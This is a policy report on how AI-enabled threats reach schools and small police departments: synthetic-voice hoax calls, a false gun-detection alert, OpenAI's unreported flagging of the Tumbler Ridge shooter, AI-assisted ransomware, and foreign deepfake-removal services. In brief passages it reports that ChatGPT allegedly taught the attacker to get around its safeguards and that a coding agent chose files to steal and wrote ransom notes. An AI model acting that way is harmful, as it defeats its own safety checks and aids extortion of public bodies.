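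A synthetic voice hides the caller's age and accent, and it lets one person threaten many towns in a day. Filion's software mostly read out a script, so a dispatcher could detect it by asking an unexpected question. That test is less useful now that AI voices can hold a conversation.

Dispatchers can also check a call in ways that don't depend on the voice. In a real shooting, many people inside the school would normally call the emergency line within a minute or two, so a single call is a reason for doubt. Hoaxers in another state can't easily reach a town's 911 centre, so they often dial the police station's ordinary number. They may also describe a room or an entrance that the school doesn't have. A dispatcher can phone the school office on a known number while officers are on their way.

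None of these signs is strong enough to justify sending no officers. But they can affect how officers arrive, since two officers who walk in and speak to the secretary are much less likely to hurt someone than a team that enters with rifles raised. If a department has only two officers on duty, a hoax also leaves the rest of the town without police while they respond.

Fake pictures can also lead to false calls, even when nobody intends to involve the police. In October 2025 teenagers copied an online prank by sending their parents AI-generated photos of a homeless man inside the family home. Some parents called 911. Police in towns including Salem, Massachusetts, and Round Rock, Texas, asked people to stop, because officers must treat such a call as a burglary with a child in the house.

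Schools and police usually have more time to assess a written threat. They can ask whether the writer names a target, a date and a weapon, and whether a student who may have written it can get a gun. Spelling and phrasing are now less reliable clues to who wrote a threat, because a student can have a chatbot rewrite it. Anybody can also fake a screenshot of a classmate making a threat, so an officer should check the account itself before going to the classmate's home.

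Reviewing an alert correctly doesn't help if the result doesn't reach the person who has to act on it. In October 2025 an AI system that scans school cameras for guns flagged a student's bag of crisps at Kenwood High School, also in Baltimore County. The district's safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal had not seen the cancellation and contacted the school's police officer, who called for help. Officers then handcuffed the 16-year-old at gunpoint. A phone call from the safety office to the principal would probably have prevented the police response.

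### When an AI company should call the police

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before killing herself, DW reported. About 25 other people were injured. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier after its systems flagged possible violence, but had not told the police (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026)).

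OpenAI's staff had reviewed the account in June 2025 and concluded that it did not show "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", the company's standard for calling the police. About a dozen employees looked at the case and some wanted to contact Canadian police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company.

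O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, set out the company's changes in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. Reviewers can now refer a user to police even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would refer the June account if it found it today. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. The attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police released her name.

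O'Leary dated the work on the criteria to "several months ago", which would put it before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have applied the looser standard to accounts it had already banned for violence, and it has said it would have referred this one under that standard. A company that lowers its threshold should review its recent bans, since there are a limited number of files and staff have already read them once.

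OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". The province sued the company in California in September. Its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the government the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). That month an American journalist also reported that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

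Since then OpenAI has added steps that don't involve the police. In July it began notifying parents when it deactivates a teenager's linked account over violence, and in October it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats with people who fixate on hurting someone (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026)). It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. As far as Rijo could find, it doesn't plan to commit to publishing referrals by country, so a police chief may still not learn how many to expect.

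#### The privacy argument

People tell chatbots things they would not post in public. According to a column on michaelgeist.ca (2026), holding companies liable for reporting private conversations also creates risks. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, calls reporting every suspicion "just not workable".

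A hypothetical calculation supports her view. Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot and that one in 100,000 of them, or 5,000 people, writes something violent enough to worry a reviewer in a given month. If ten of them really mean to hurt someone and police visit all 5,000, officers will visit 499 people who were joking, writing fiction or venting for every one who is dangerous. OpenAI has also pointed out that unannounced police visits can distress young people, and some such visits go badly wrong.

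A legal duty could make this worse. Neilson argues in *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that severe penalties and unclear obligations in a Canadian bill would push companies to keep, monitor and disclose more. Neilson works for a civil liberties group that opposes the bill, but the US reporting law on child sexual exploitation already has this effect. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, and made a little over 200 police referrals about violence in the following quarter. If companies reported violent talk as freely as they report child sexual abuse material, the warnings that matter could end up in a queue like the one Oregon's task force had before it hired analysts.

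A referral can also mislead police. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom police held for 54 days after OpenAI told the FBI about messages in which he allegedly discussed killing his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. An officer who sees only half a conversation can't tell whether a man was planning a murder or writing a story, so companies should send both sides.

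#### What police already knew

Police in Tumbler Ridge already knew the attacker. They had earlier seized guns from the household, and the lawful owner, who was not the attacker, had petitioned to get them back (Unpublished's *Why Forcing AI Companies to Report Violent Threats Might Be a Mistake*). The essay argues from this that the professionals closest to the case knew far more than OpenAI did. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, the same author, law professor Robert Diab, wants companies to draw on more mental health and police expertise when detecting danger, and thinks the deeper failure may lie in mental health care.

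The same fact is also the best argument for a referral. OpenAI knew about the chats and the police knew about the guns, and either would have worried more if it had known both. A warning is also much more useful to a department that knows the family than to a reviewer in San Francisco. An officer who got a call in June 2025 could have checked the name against the department's records in minutes, though this might have changed nothing, since police who knew about the household had already allowed the guns to be returned.

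Eby wants a consistent national threshold for reporting people who plot violence, 620 CKRM reported. A sensible threshold would cover users who appear to say they intend to hurt someone, even if they give no date, and would exclude fiction, questions about past attacks and general anger. It would still miss some attackers and send police to some harmless people. Companies could also refer fewer people to police if they first contacted a parent linked to the user's account, except where the parent might be the target, as one was in Tumbler Ridge.

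US companies have no national clearinghouse for such warnings, so they have to find the right local department themselves or rely on the FBI to pass the warning on. In October, OpenAI cited two cases to show that its referrals work, and one concerned cyberstalking in South Palm Beach, Florida, a town of about 1,500 people. A small department should publish one monitored address for urgent warnings and decide in advance who will visit the user, ideally with a mental health worker. It can then send the company an emergency request for the user's records. OpenAI received 28 such requests in the first half of 2026.

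### Attacks on school and town networks

AI also helps criminals break into the computers these institutions depend on. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported that one criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including emergency services and government bodies. The agent helped choose which files to take and wrote the ransom notes, some of which demanded more than $500,000. One person could now do work that once needed a skilled team, and a school district with a single technician is an easy target.

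Recovery from a cyberattack looks much the same whether or not the attackers used AI. In July 2025 hackers broke into the computer systems of St Paul, Minnesota, and the city shut down most of its network to contain them. Governor Tim Walz sent the National Guard's cyber specialists, and the FBI and private firms also helped. The city refused to pay a ransom, and the attackers published some of its files. Thousands of employees had to reset their passwords in person.

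St Paul is a state capital with about 300,000 people, but a small town will more often depend on its insurer, which usually chooses the recovery firm, and on the state's technology office. The technician should disconnect infected machines from the network but leave them switched on, because some evidence disappears when they lose power. Someone also needs a printed list of phone numbers, since the contacts file may be on a server nobody can open.

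Federal help has shrunk. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a nonprofit service, used to give state and local governments free threat warnings and round-the-clock help with incidents. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, stopped funding the center at the end of September 2025, and the center now charges members. CISA still employs regional advisers and offers free scans for security weaknesses.

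Congress also created a $1 billion grant programme in 2021 for state and local cybersecurity. Its yearly funding fell from about $375 million for 2023 to about $92 million for 2025, the last year the original law funded. In January 2025, the Federal Communications Commission chose about 700 participants for a three-year, $200 million trial that pays for security tools for schools and libraries. The United States has roughly 13,000 school districts, so most are not in the trial.

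## Which national support would help local institutions

Many of the mistakes in these cases came from people who were dealing with a fake nude for the first time. Australia, Britain and South Korea each run national services whose staff handle such images every week. American schools and police have NCMEC, the ICAC task forces and the FTC's complaint site, but none of these is responsible for guiding a principal or patrol officer through the first day of a case.

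### Australia's eSafety Commissioner

eSafety is an independent regulator with powers over online services. It had 222 staff in June 2025, according to ACMA (2025), the Australian communications authority that employs them. People can complain to eSafety about intimate images shared without consent, bullying of a child, serious abuse of an adult, or illegal content such as CSAM. Its investigators usually begin by telling the platform about the image. If that doesn't work, they can order the platform, its hosting company or the person who posted the image to take all reasonable steps to remove it within 24 hours, and can fine those who don't.

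In the year to June 2025, eSafety received 6,596 complaints about intimate images and reported success in 96.2% of the cases where it had finished acting. It counts removals, police referrals and orders against the person responsible as successes, so platforms may have removed a smaller share of the images. The 90% success rate it reported for bullying of children needs even more care, because it covers only the 848 of 3,406 complaints where eSafety contacted a platform. Some of the other complaints fell short of the legal threshold, and in others the material had already disappeared, as it often does on Snapchat.

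eSafety did not need to issue any formal notices about intimate images that year. Platforms may cooperate because they know an order could follow. But Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline has no power to order anything, and it reports that over 94% of the images it flags come down. The two rates measure different things, and each organisation calculated its own. Together they suggest that an experienced person who knows whom to contact can get most images removed, with or without legal powers. eSafety's powers are weakest where victims need them most. Its biggest obstacles are foreign pornography and "leak" sites, many of which hide their location and have no contact point.

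Australian schools don't always use the help available. In June 2025 eSafety (2025) released a toolkit with a step-by-step guide and wrote to education ministers, urging them to make sure schools followed child protection and reporting laws, because it was hearing that some schools did not report deepfakes to the police. It has since helped introduce a school-based reporting system, according to The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026).

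eSafety can do much less about fakes that aren't sexual. It told a parliamentary inquiry in October 2026 that it may be unable to seek removal of a face swap or a harmful meme, even one that causes deep distress. Only about 10% of the complaints it received about abuse of adults in 2024–25 met the legal threshold. A principal in Eric Eiswert's position, targeted with a faked racist recording, might not get an order from eSafety.

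### Britain's Report Remove service and school guidance

Report Remove, the British service for under-18s, began nationally in 2021 and is run by Childline and the Internet Watch Foundation. A child uploads the image or gives its web address, and an analyst at the foundation checks whether it is illegal. If it is, the analyst makes a hash, sends it to the foundation's member companies and asks any site showing the image to remove it. A stranger therefore sees the picture, which doesn't happen with NCMEC's service, but companies receive hashes only of images that a trained person has confirmed are illegal. Report Remove handles roughly a thousand reports a year. A child who has heard rumours of an image but has no copy or link can't use either service.

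British schools also have national advice on what to do when pupils share nudes, including AI-generated ones. Every school in England must have a designated safeguarding lead, a senior member of staff responsible for child protection. The advice tells staff to report the incident to the lead and not to view, copy or share the picture. The lead holds a short review meeting with the relevant staff. The lead should refer the case to the police or children's social care immediately if an adult is involved, somebody has coerced or blackmailed a child, a child in the picture is under 13, or a child is at immediate risk. The school may handle milder cases itself.

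Since 2016 police in England and Wales have also been able to record such an offence while deciding that formal action against the child is not in the public interest. A head can therefore call the police without starting a prosecution, though in rare cases the record can still appear on a later background check. American police have discretion too, but a principal can't know in advance how a particular department will use it, which is one reason some hesitate to call.

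### South Korea after the 2024 wave

In August 2024 South Koreans learned of chat rooms on the messaging app Telegram where users traded sexual deepfakes of girls and women, some of them sorted by school. By late September the education ministry had counted more than 800 victims, nearly all of them students. Parliament made it a crime to possess or watch a sexual deepfake, with a maximum sentence of three years, and stopped requiring prosecutors to prove that the maker meant to distribute it. Police could already work undercover when victims were minors. Parliament let them begin without prior approval in urgent cases, and since June 2025 they have been able to work undercover when victims are adults too.

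Police recorded 1,202 deepfake sex crimes in 2024, up from 180 the year before. Part of the rise must be due to publicity, because more victims knew the police would listen. Police identified 682 suspects, of whom 548 were teenagers, including 104 who were under 14 and too young for criminal punishment. A country that invests heavily in policing deepfakes can expect most of its suspects to be children.

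South Korea had the advantage of an existing national victim support centre, which a state-funded institute opened in 2018. Its staff search for a victim's images, ask sites to delete them, check for new copies and refer people to counsellors and lawyers. It helped 10,305 people in 2024, and 1,384 of those cases involved fake or edited images, more than three times as many as in 2023. The centre has only a few dozen staff, so each handles hundreds of victims a year.

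| Service | Power over websites | Staff | Caseload | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety, Australia | Can order removal within 24 hours and fine companies | 222, for all its work | 6,596 complaints about intimate images in 2024–25 | Success in 96.2% of finished cases |
| Report Remove, UK | None, but member companies cooperate | Shared between two charities | Roughly a thousand reports a year | No public count of copies blocked |
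| Victim support centre, South Korea | Asks sites to delete, and another state body can block them | A few dozen | 10,305 victims in 2024 | About 300,000 acts of removal support |

### What would require a national regulator

Much of this help doesn't depend on a regulator. Charities run the British service, and the South Korean centre mostly asks sites to delete images. But only a regulator could order a platform to remove a particular girl's picture, give a nudify company two weeks to change its service, or tell search engines to stop listing that service. The FTC can seek penalties from a platform that ignores valid removal requests, but it doesn't take up individual victims' cases.

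A US version of Australia's eSafety Commissioner would be expensive. The Australian government raised the office's base funding from A$10.3 million to A$42.5 million a year in 2023, according to Information Age's *Govt quadruples funding for eSafety Commissioner*. Scaled to the US population, the higher figure is about US$350 million a year, though that includes eSafety's work on terrorist content, age limits and lessons for older people. A US office would also face a serious free speech challenge. In 2025 an Australian tribunal overturned an eSafety order against a post on X that insulted a transgender activist, because the post did not meet the law's threshold. American courts would be much less tolerant of a federal office that judged whether insults between adults were abusive enough to remove.

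A smaller reform would avoid most of that problem. Congress could fund a desk at the FTC to contact platforms on behalf of people who have already filed a request under the Take It Down Act. The desk would deal only with images the Act covers, and platforms could still dispute a request. If Americans complained at the same rate as Australians, it would receive about 83,000 complaints a year. At two hours per complaint, it would need about 100 staff. They would cost $17 million a year at the $170,000 per post that Oregon paid to expand its task force.

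### An expert advice line

Several Pennsylvania districts were slow to report because staff did not know how to handle the images. A national advice line would give principals and patrol officers one number to call. Advisers would tell callers whom their state requires them to notify, warn them not to copy the picture, help officers draft a request that a platform preserve its records, and call back the next day. NCMEC is the obvious host because it already works with the platforms and the task forces. It would first need to settle when an adviser must report what a caller says.

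Britain has had such a line for professionals who work with children since 2011, and its staff can also raise cases with platforms. In 2024–25 eSafety opened a phone service for frontline workers who support victims of technology-facilitated abuse, mainly in cases of domestic and sexual violence. ACMA describes how eSafety set up the service but gives no evidence on whether callers' cases went better. These examples show that such a line can be run, but nobody seems to have measured how much it helps.

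The line would be cheap by federal standards. If 1,000 schools and 1,000 police departments called it in a year and each case took five hours, six advisers could handle the work. With a lawyer, a manager and cover for evenings, it might need ten people and cost under $2 million. The office could plan leave around the school year, because eSafety gets more complaints about bullying in term time than in the holidays.

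A school that wants to keep an incident quiet won't call an adviser. Pfefferkorn notes that people interviewed for the Stanford study suspected some schools had failed to report incidents to keep them quiet. An advice line would do little about such schools unless parents could call it too. Parents still waiting to hear from the principal could then learn the same afternoon that they can go to the police themselves.

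### Laboratory time for phones

Phones often wait months for examination. The FBI already runs regional laboratories with local agencies, and Congress could expand these instead of building a new network. But larger organisations do not necessarily have shorter queues. In 2022, inspectors found more than 25,000 devices waiting for examination in England and Wales, where most of the 43 regional police forces are far larger than a typical American department.

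More serious cases might use up any added general capacity before it reached a school case. Paying for examiner time reserved for cases between students would avoid this. Pennsylvania might have 20 or 30 school cases a year. With three phones in each, that is at most 90 phones, which one examiner could handle at two a week. The cost would be one salary plus software licences.

A laboratory director could reasonably reply that the same examiner would do more good working on the case of a father who is abusing his daughter. The best answer is to split the work, because copying an unlocked phone usually takes hours, while studying its contents can take weeks. The examiner could copy every student's phone in the week it arrives, which saves the evidence and lets the family have the phone back, and leave the full study until more urgent cases are finished. This won't help with a phone that nobody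 can unlock.

### One route to companies, with deadlines

Officers who handle one online case a year may not know which company holds the evidence or where to send a request. In a 2018 survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, police ranked identifying the right company as their biggest difficulty with digital evidence. The nonprofit SEARCH already keeps a free list of companies' legal contacts, and an FBI-run centre in Virginia gives local police technical advice. The centre's budget was about $11 million at the time of the survey.

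Congress could turn that centre into a single portal. A verified officer would name the app and the account, and the portal would send the request to the right legal department. Companies would have to confirm a preservation request within a day and answer a subpoena or warrant within a fixed time. Since August 2026, European Union rules on electronic evidence have let authorities in one member country order a provider in another to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. Similar deadlines could help American police get data from AI companies, including small ones that have never published instructions for law enforcement.

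Criminals exploit companies' willingness to help the police quickly. In 2021 hackers sent fake emergency requests from police email accounts they had broken into, and Apple and Meta gave them users' details. A short deadline leaves a company less time to notice a fake. A portal that checks each officer's identity would be safer than accepting email from thousands of departments, but a break-in at the portal would be worse than a break-in at any one department. A ten-day deadline for ordinary requests would leave time for checks. The deadline for preserving data can be almost immediate because the company discloses nothing at that stage.

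Schools need a different route, because they have no right to users' records. In 2025 Instagram began prioritising reports from American schools that join its partnership programme, and it aims to review them within 48 hours. This helps with cases the Take It Down Act doesn't cover, such as a fake account that mocks a teacher. Other platforms could do the same without a new law.

### A model policy and standard training

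Model policies already exist, but few staff seem to know what their own school's policy says. Federal law bars the Education Department from dictating what schools teach, and school districts make their own rules, so a national standard would mostly have to work through the states. Pfefferkorn suggests that states consider treating deepfake nudes as bullying and encourage schools to write detailed response plans and set aside money for them.

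A state could set a few steps for every school to follow when a fake of a girl is reported. The school would name a person to tell, forbid copying the fake, call the police and the girl's parents that day, and separate her from the accused student. School boards would still decide penalties, since communities disagree about punishment and few parents want schools to refer a student to the police for a first offence. Reporting duties also differ from state to state, so one national text would be wrong somewhere. These are good arguments for local control, but they don't justify telling a girl's parents about a fake the same day in one district and the following week in another.

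In Australia, eSafety gave 398 training and awareness sessions in 2024–25 to more than 47,000 people, 26,061 of them in sessions for the education sector. If all of those were teachers, the sessions reached about one in twelve of the country's teachers. eSafety's self-paced modules for staff remain voluntary, though more school systems have made them part of their regular training. Attendance figures don't show whether teachers later handled reports properly, and the commissioner was still finding unreported incidents at the end of that year. Training probably works best when a rule also requires staff to act on it.

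The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has scheduled a December 2026 session on the Take It Down Act for librarians, whom it describes as "a trusted source for information in your community". Librarians can help people who have no computer at home fill in removal requests. The session costs the agency very little, but a single event can reach only a fraction of the country's roughly 9,000 public library systems, so a recording and a one-page checklist would matter more than the session itself. The checklist should warn librarians not to open or save a sexual image of a minor while they help.

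### Steady funding for investigators

Oregon's task force cleared its queue of unread tips soon after hiring two analysts. Giving each of the 61 task forces two analysts would cost about $21 million a year at Oregon's rates. The Justice Department could pay for them through its existing grants if Congress commits the money for several years. Few people will leave a secure job for one that may end in a year. In return, states would have to promise not to cut their own spending. Small departments need different help, such as the overtime grants that Florida now allows for affiliate agencies.

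People who prefer prevention worry that more investigators will bring more children into court. South Korea's figures support this concern, as do randomised trials in which formal processing did not reduce young people's offending. Pfefferkorn adds that the United States already locks up young people at higher rates than other countries. Some legislators who had sponsored laws on AI-generated CSAM admitted to her team that they had not really had child offenders in mind.

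Nobody has shown that prevention lessons reduce the number of students who make fakes. The choice between prevention and investigation matters less for analysts than for other staff, because most of an analyst's work is finding the few tips that concern a child in danger, and reading a tip early doesn't have to lead to a charge. A state that pays for more investigators could also require prosecutors to offer diversion for a first offence by a young teenager. A few states already include counselling or education programmes for young or first-time offenders in their laws on AI-generated CSAM.

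### Required AI labels on reports to NCMEC

Platforms rarely mark files as AI-generated in their CyberTipline reports, which leaves NCMEC and the police to work out whether the child in a picture is real.

A useful rule would require a company whose own system made the picture to say so in its report to NCMEC, and to include the uploaded photo and the user's request. Other platforms would answer "yes", "no" or "don't know", and give their reason if they had one, because requiring every platform to label every file would produce guesses. Every company would also say whether the picture appears to show a real person. Congress would have to amend the reporting law, and NCMEC would change its form. The cost would fall mostly on companies and should be small, because they would send only records they already hold. xAI already adds users' prompts to its reports, which shows that this is practical.

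Defence lawyers might argue that the rule turns companies into agents of the police. If the government makes a company search its users' files, the Fourth Amendment can apply to the search, and a court may exclude the evidence. This is a good reason for Congress not to require companies to run detection software on every image. It is legally much safer to require a company that files a report to include information it already has.

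### A national record of incidents

The Stanford team's interviewees disagreed about whether fakes in schools were rare or common, and Pfefferkorn suspects that schools handle many incidents internally. Without a count of incidents, nobody can tell whether a new law or a lesson has helped.

A national office that collects reports can notice patterns that a single school would have no reason to see. Between January and March 2026, Australia's eSafety office received more than 100 reports of anonymous accounts that targeted schools and their staff with pictures from official school websites and social media. In July it advised schools to review how they share photos, according to Human Rights Watch's *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026). But complaints are a poor measure of how common the problem is. eSafety said in 2025 that reports from under-18s about altered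 intimate images had more than doubled in 18 months compared with the previous seven years' total. It didn't give the number of reports, and it suspected that many more cases went unreported.

The cheapest way to count harms from generative AI in American schools would be to add a question to the Education Department's civil rights survey, which already asks nearly every public school about harassment. The results would probably be unreliable, because schools seem to underreport. The American Association of University Women found that 79% of schools with any of grades 7 to 12 reported no allegations of sexual harassment for 2015–16. Schools that answered accurately would look worse to parents and reporters than schools that entered zero.

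An anonymous survey of a representative sample of schools would avoid most of that problem. Principals would report the number of incidents, how they learned of each one, how soon they called the police and what happened to the students involved. The government would publish only national and state figures, because in a small school even a count of one can identify a girl. Pfefferkorn accepts that sharing data without names could still pose some privacy risk. The department would also need people to do the work, because it cut nearly all the staff of its statistics centre in 2025.

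### Duties on app makers and app stores

All seven proposals help institutions deal with fakes that someone has already made or that they expect. Legislators could instead target the companies that supply the tools, and Australia has the longest record of doing so. In September 2025 eSafety formally warned a British company whose three nudify services were getting about 100,000 Australian visits a month. That November, eSafety (2025) announced that the company had withdrawn the services from Australia. The services later returned under new owners, with age checks.

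In May 2026 eSafety gave another nudifying service, with 50,000 visits a month, 14 days to introduce age checks, according to its *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*. That service and two related ones blocked Australian users instead. By October eight of the most widely used services had left or tightened their rules, The Queenslander reported. They acted under threat of a penalty of up to A$49.5 million and an order to search engines to stop listing their sites. eSafety is also examining whether app stores and search engines meet their own duties.

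These are real results for an office of 222 people, but they measure access to services rather than harm to students. Some students will have moved to smaller sites or disguised their location, and no published figures show fewer incidents in Australian schools. Age checks also don't stop adults from making fake nudes of other adults, so they protect a teacher only from younger pupils. The Australian government said in September 2025 that it would legislate a full ban.

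Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI nudification apps and AI systems for making child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the Act's bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and national authorities do most of the enforcement. The ban is too new to have results. Regulators can enforce it against a company with customers or assets in Europe, but an anonymous operator with neither may ignore it, as some sites already ignore removal requests.

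Supporters of these duties argue that the companies profiting from the tools should bear the cost, and that blocking an image from being made avoids the need for detectives, laboratories and counsellors. In the United States the duties face First Amendment objections, and an appeals court has put Minnesota's ban on hold. App stores may be easier to hold accountable. The boy in the Radnor case paid through Apple's app store, so the payment was handled by a company with a legal department and a reputation to protect.

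The Radnor case also shows that such duties would miss some apps. Movely, the app that parents named, is not a nudify app, and neither is Grok. A ban on apps that advertise undressing would cover neither, and a wider ban raises the objections xAI has made in Minnesota. Even a rule that stopped half of all fakes would leave hundreds of American schools with a case each year. Money is not the main conflict between the two approaches, since companies would pay for most of their own compliance, and the advice line and the analysts together would cost about $23 million a year.
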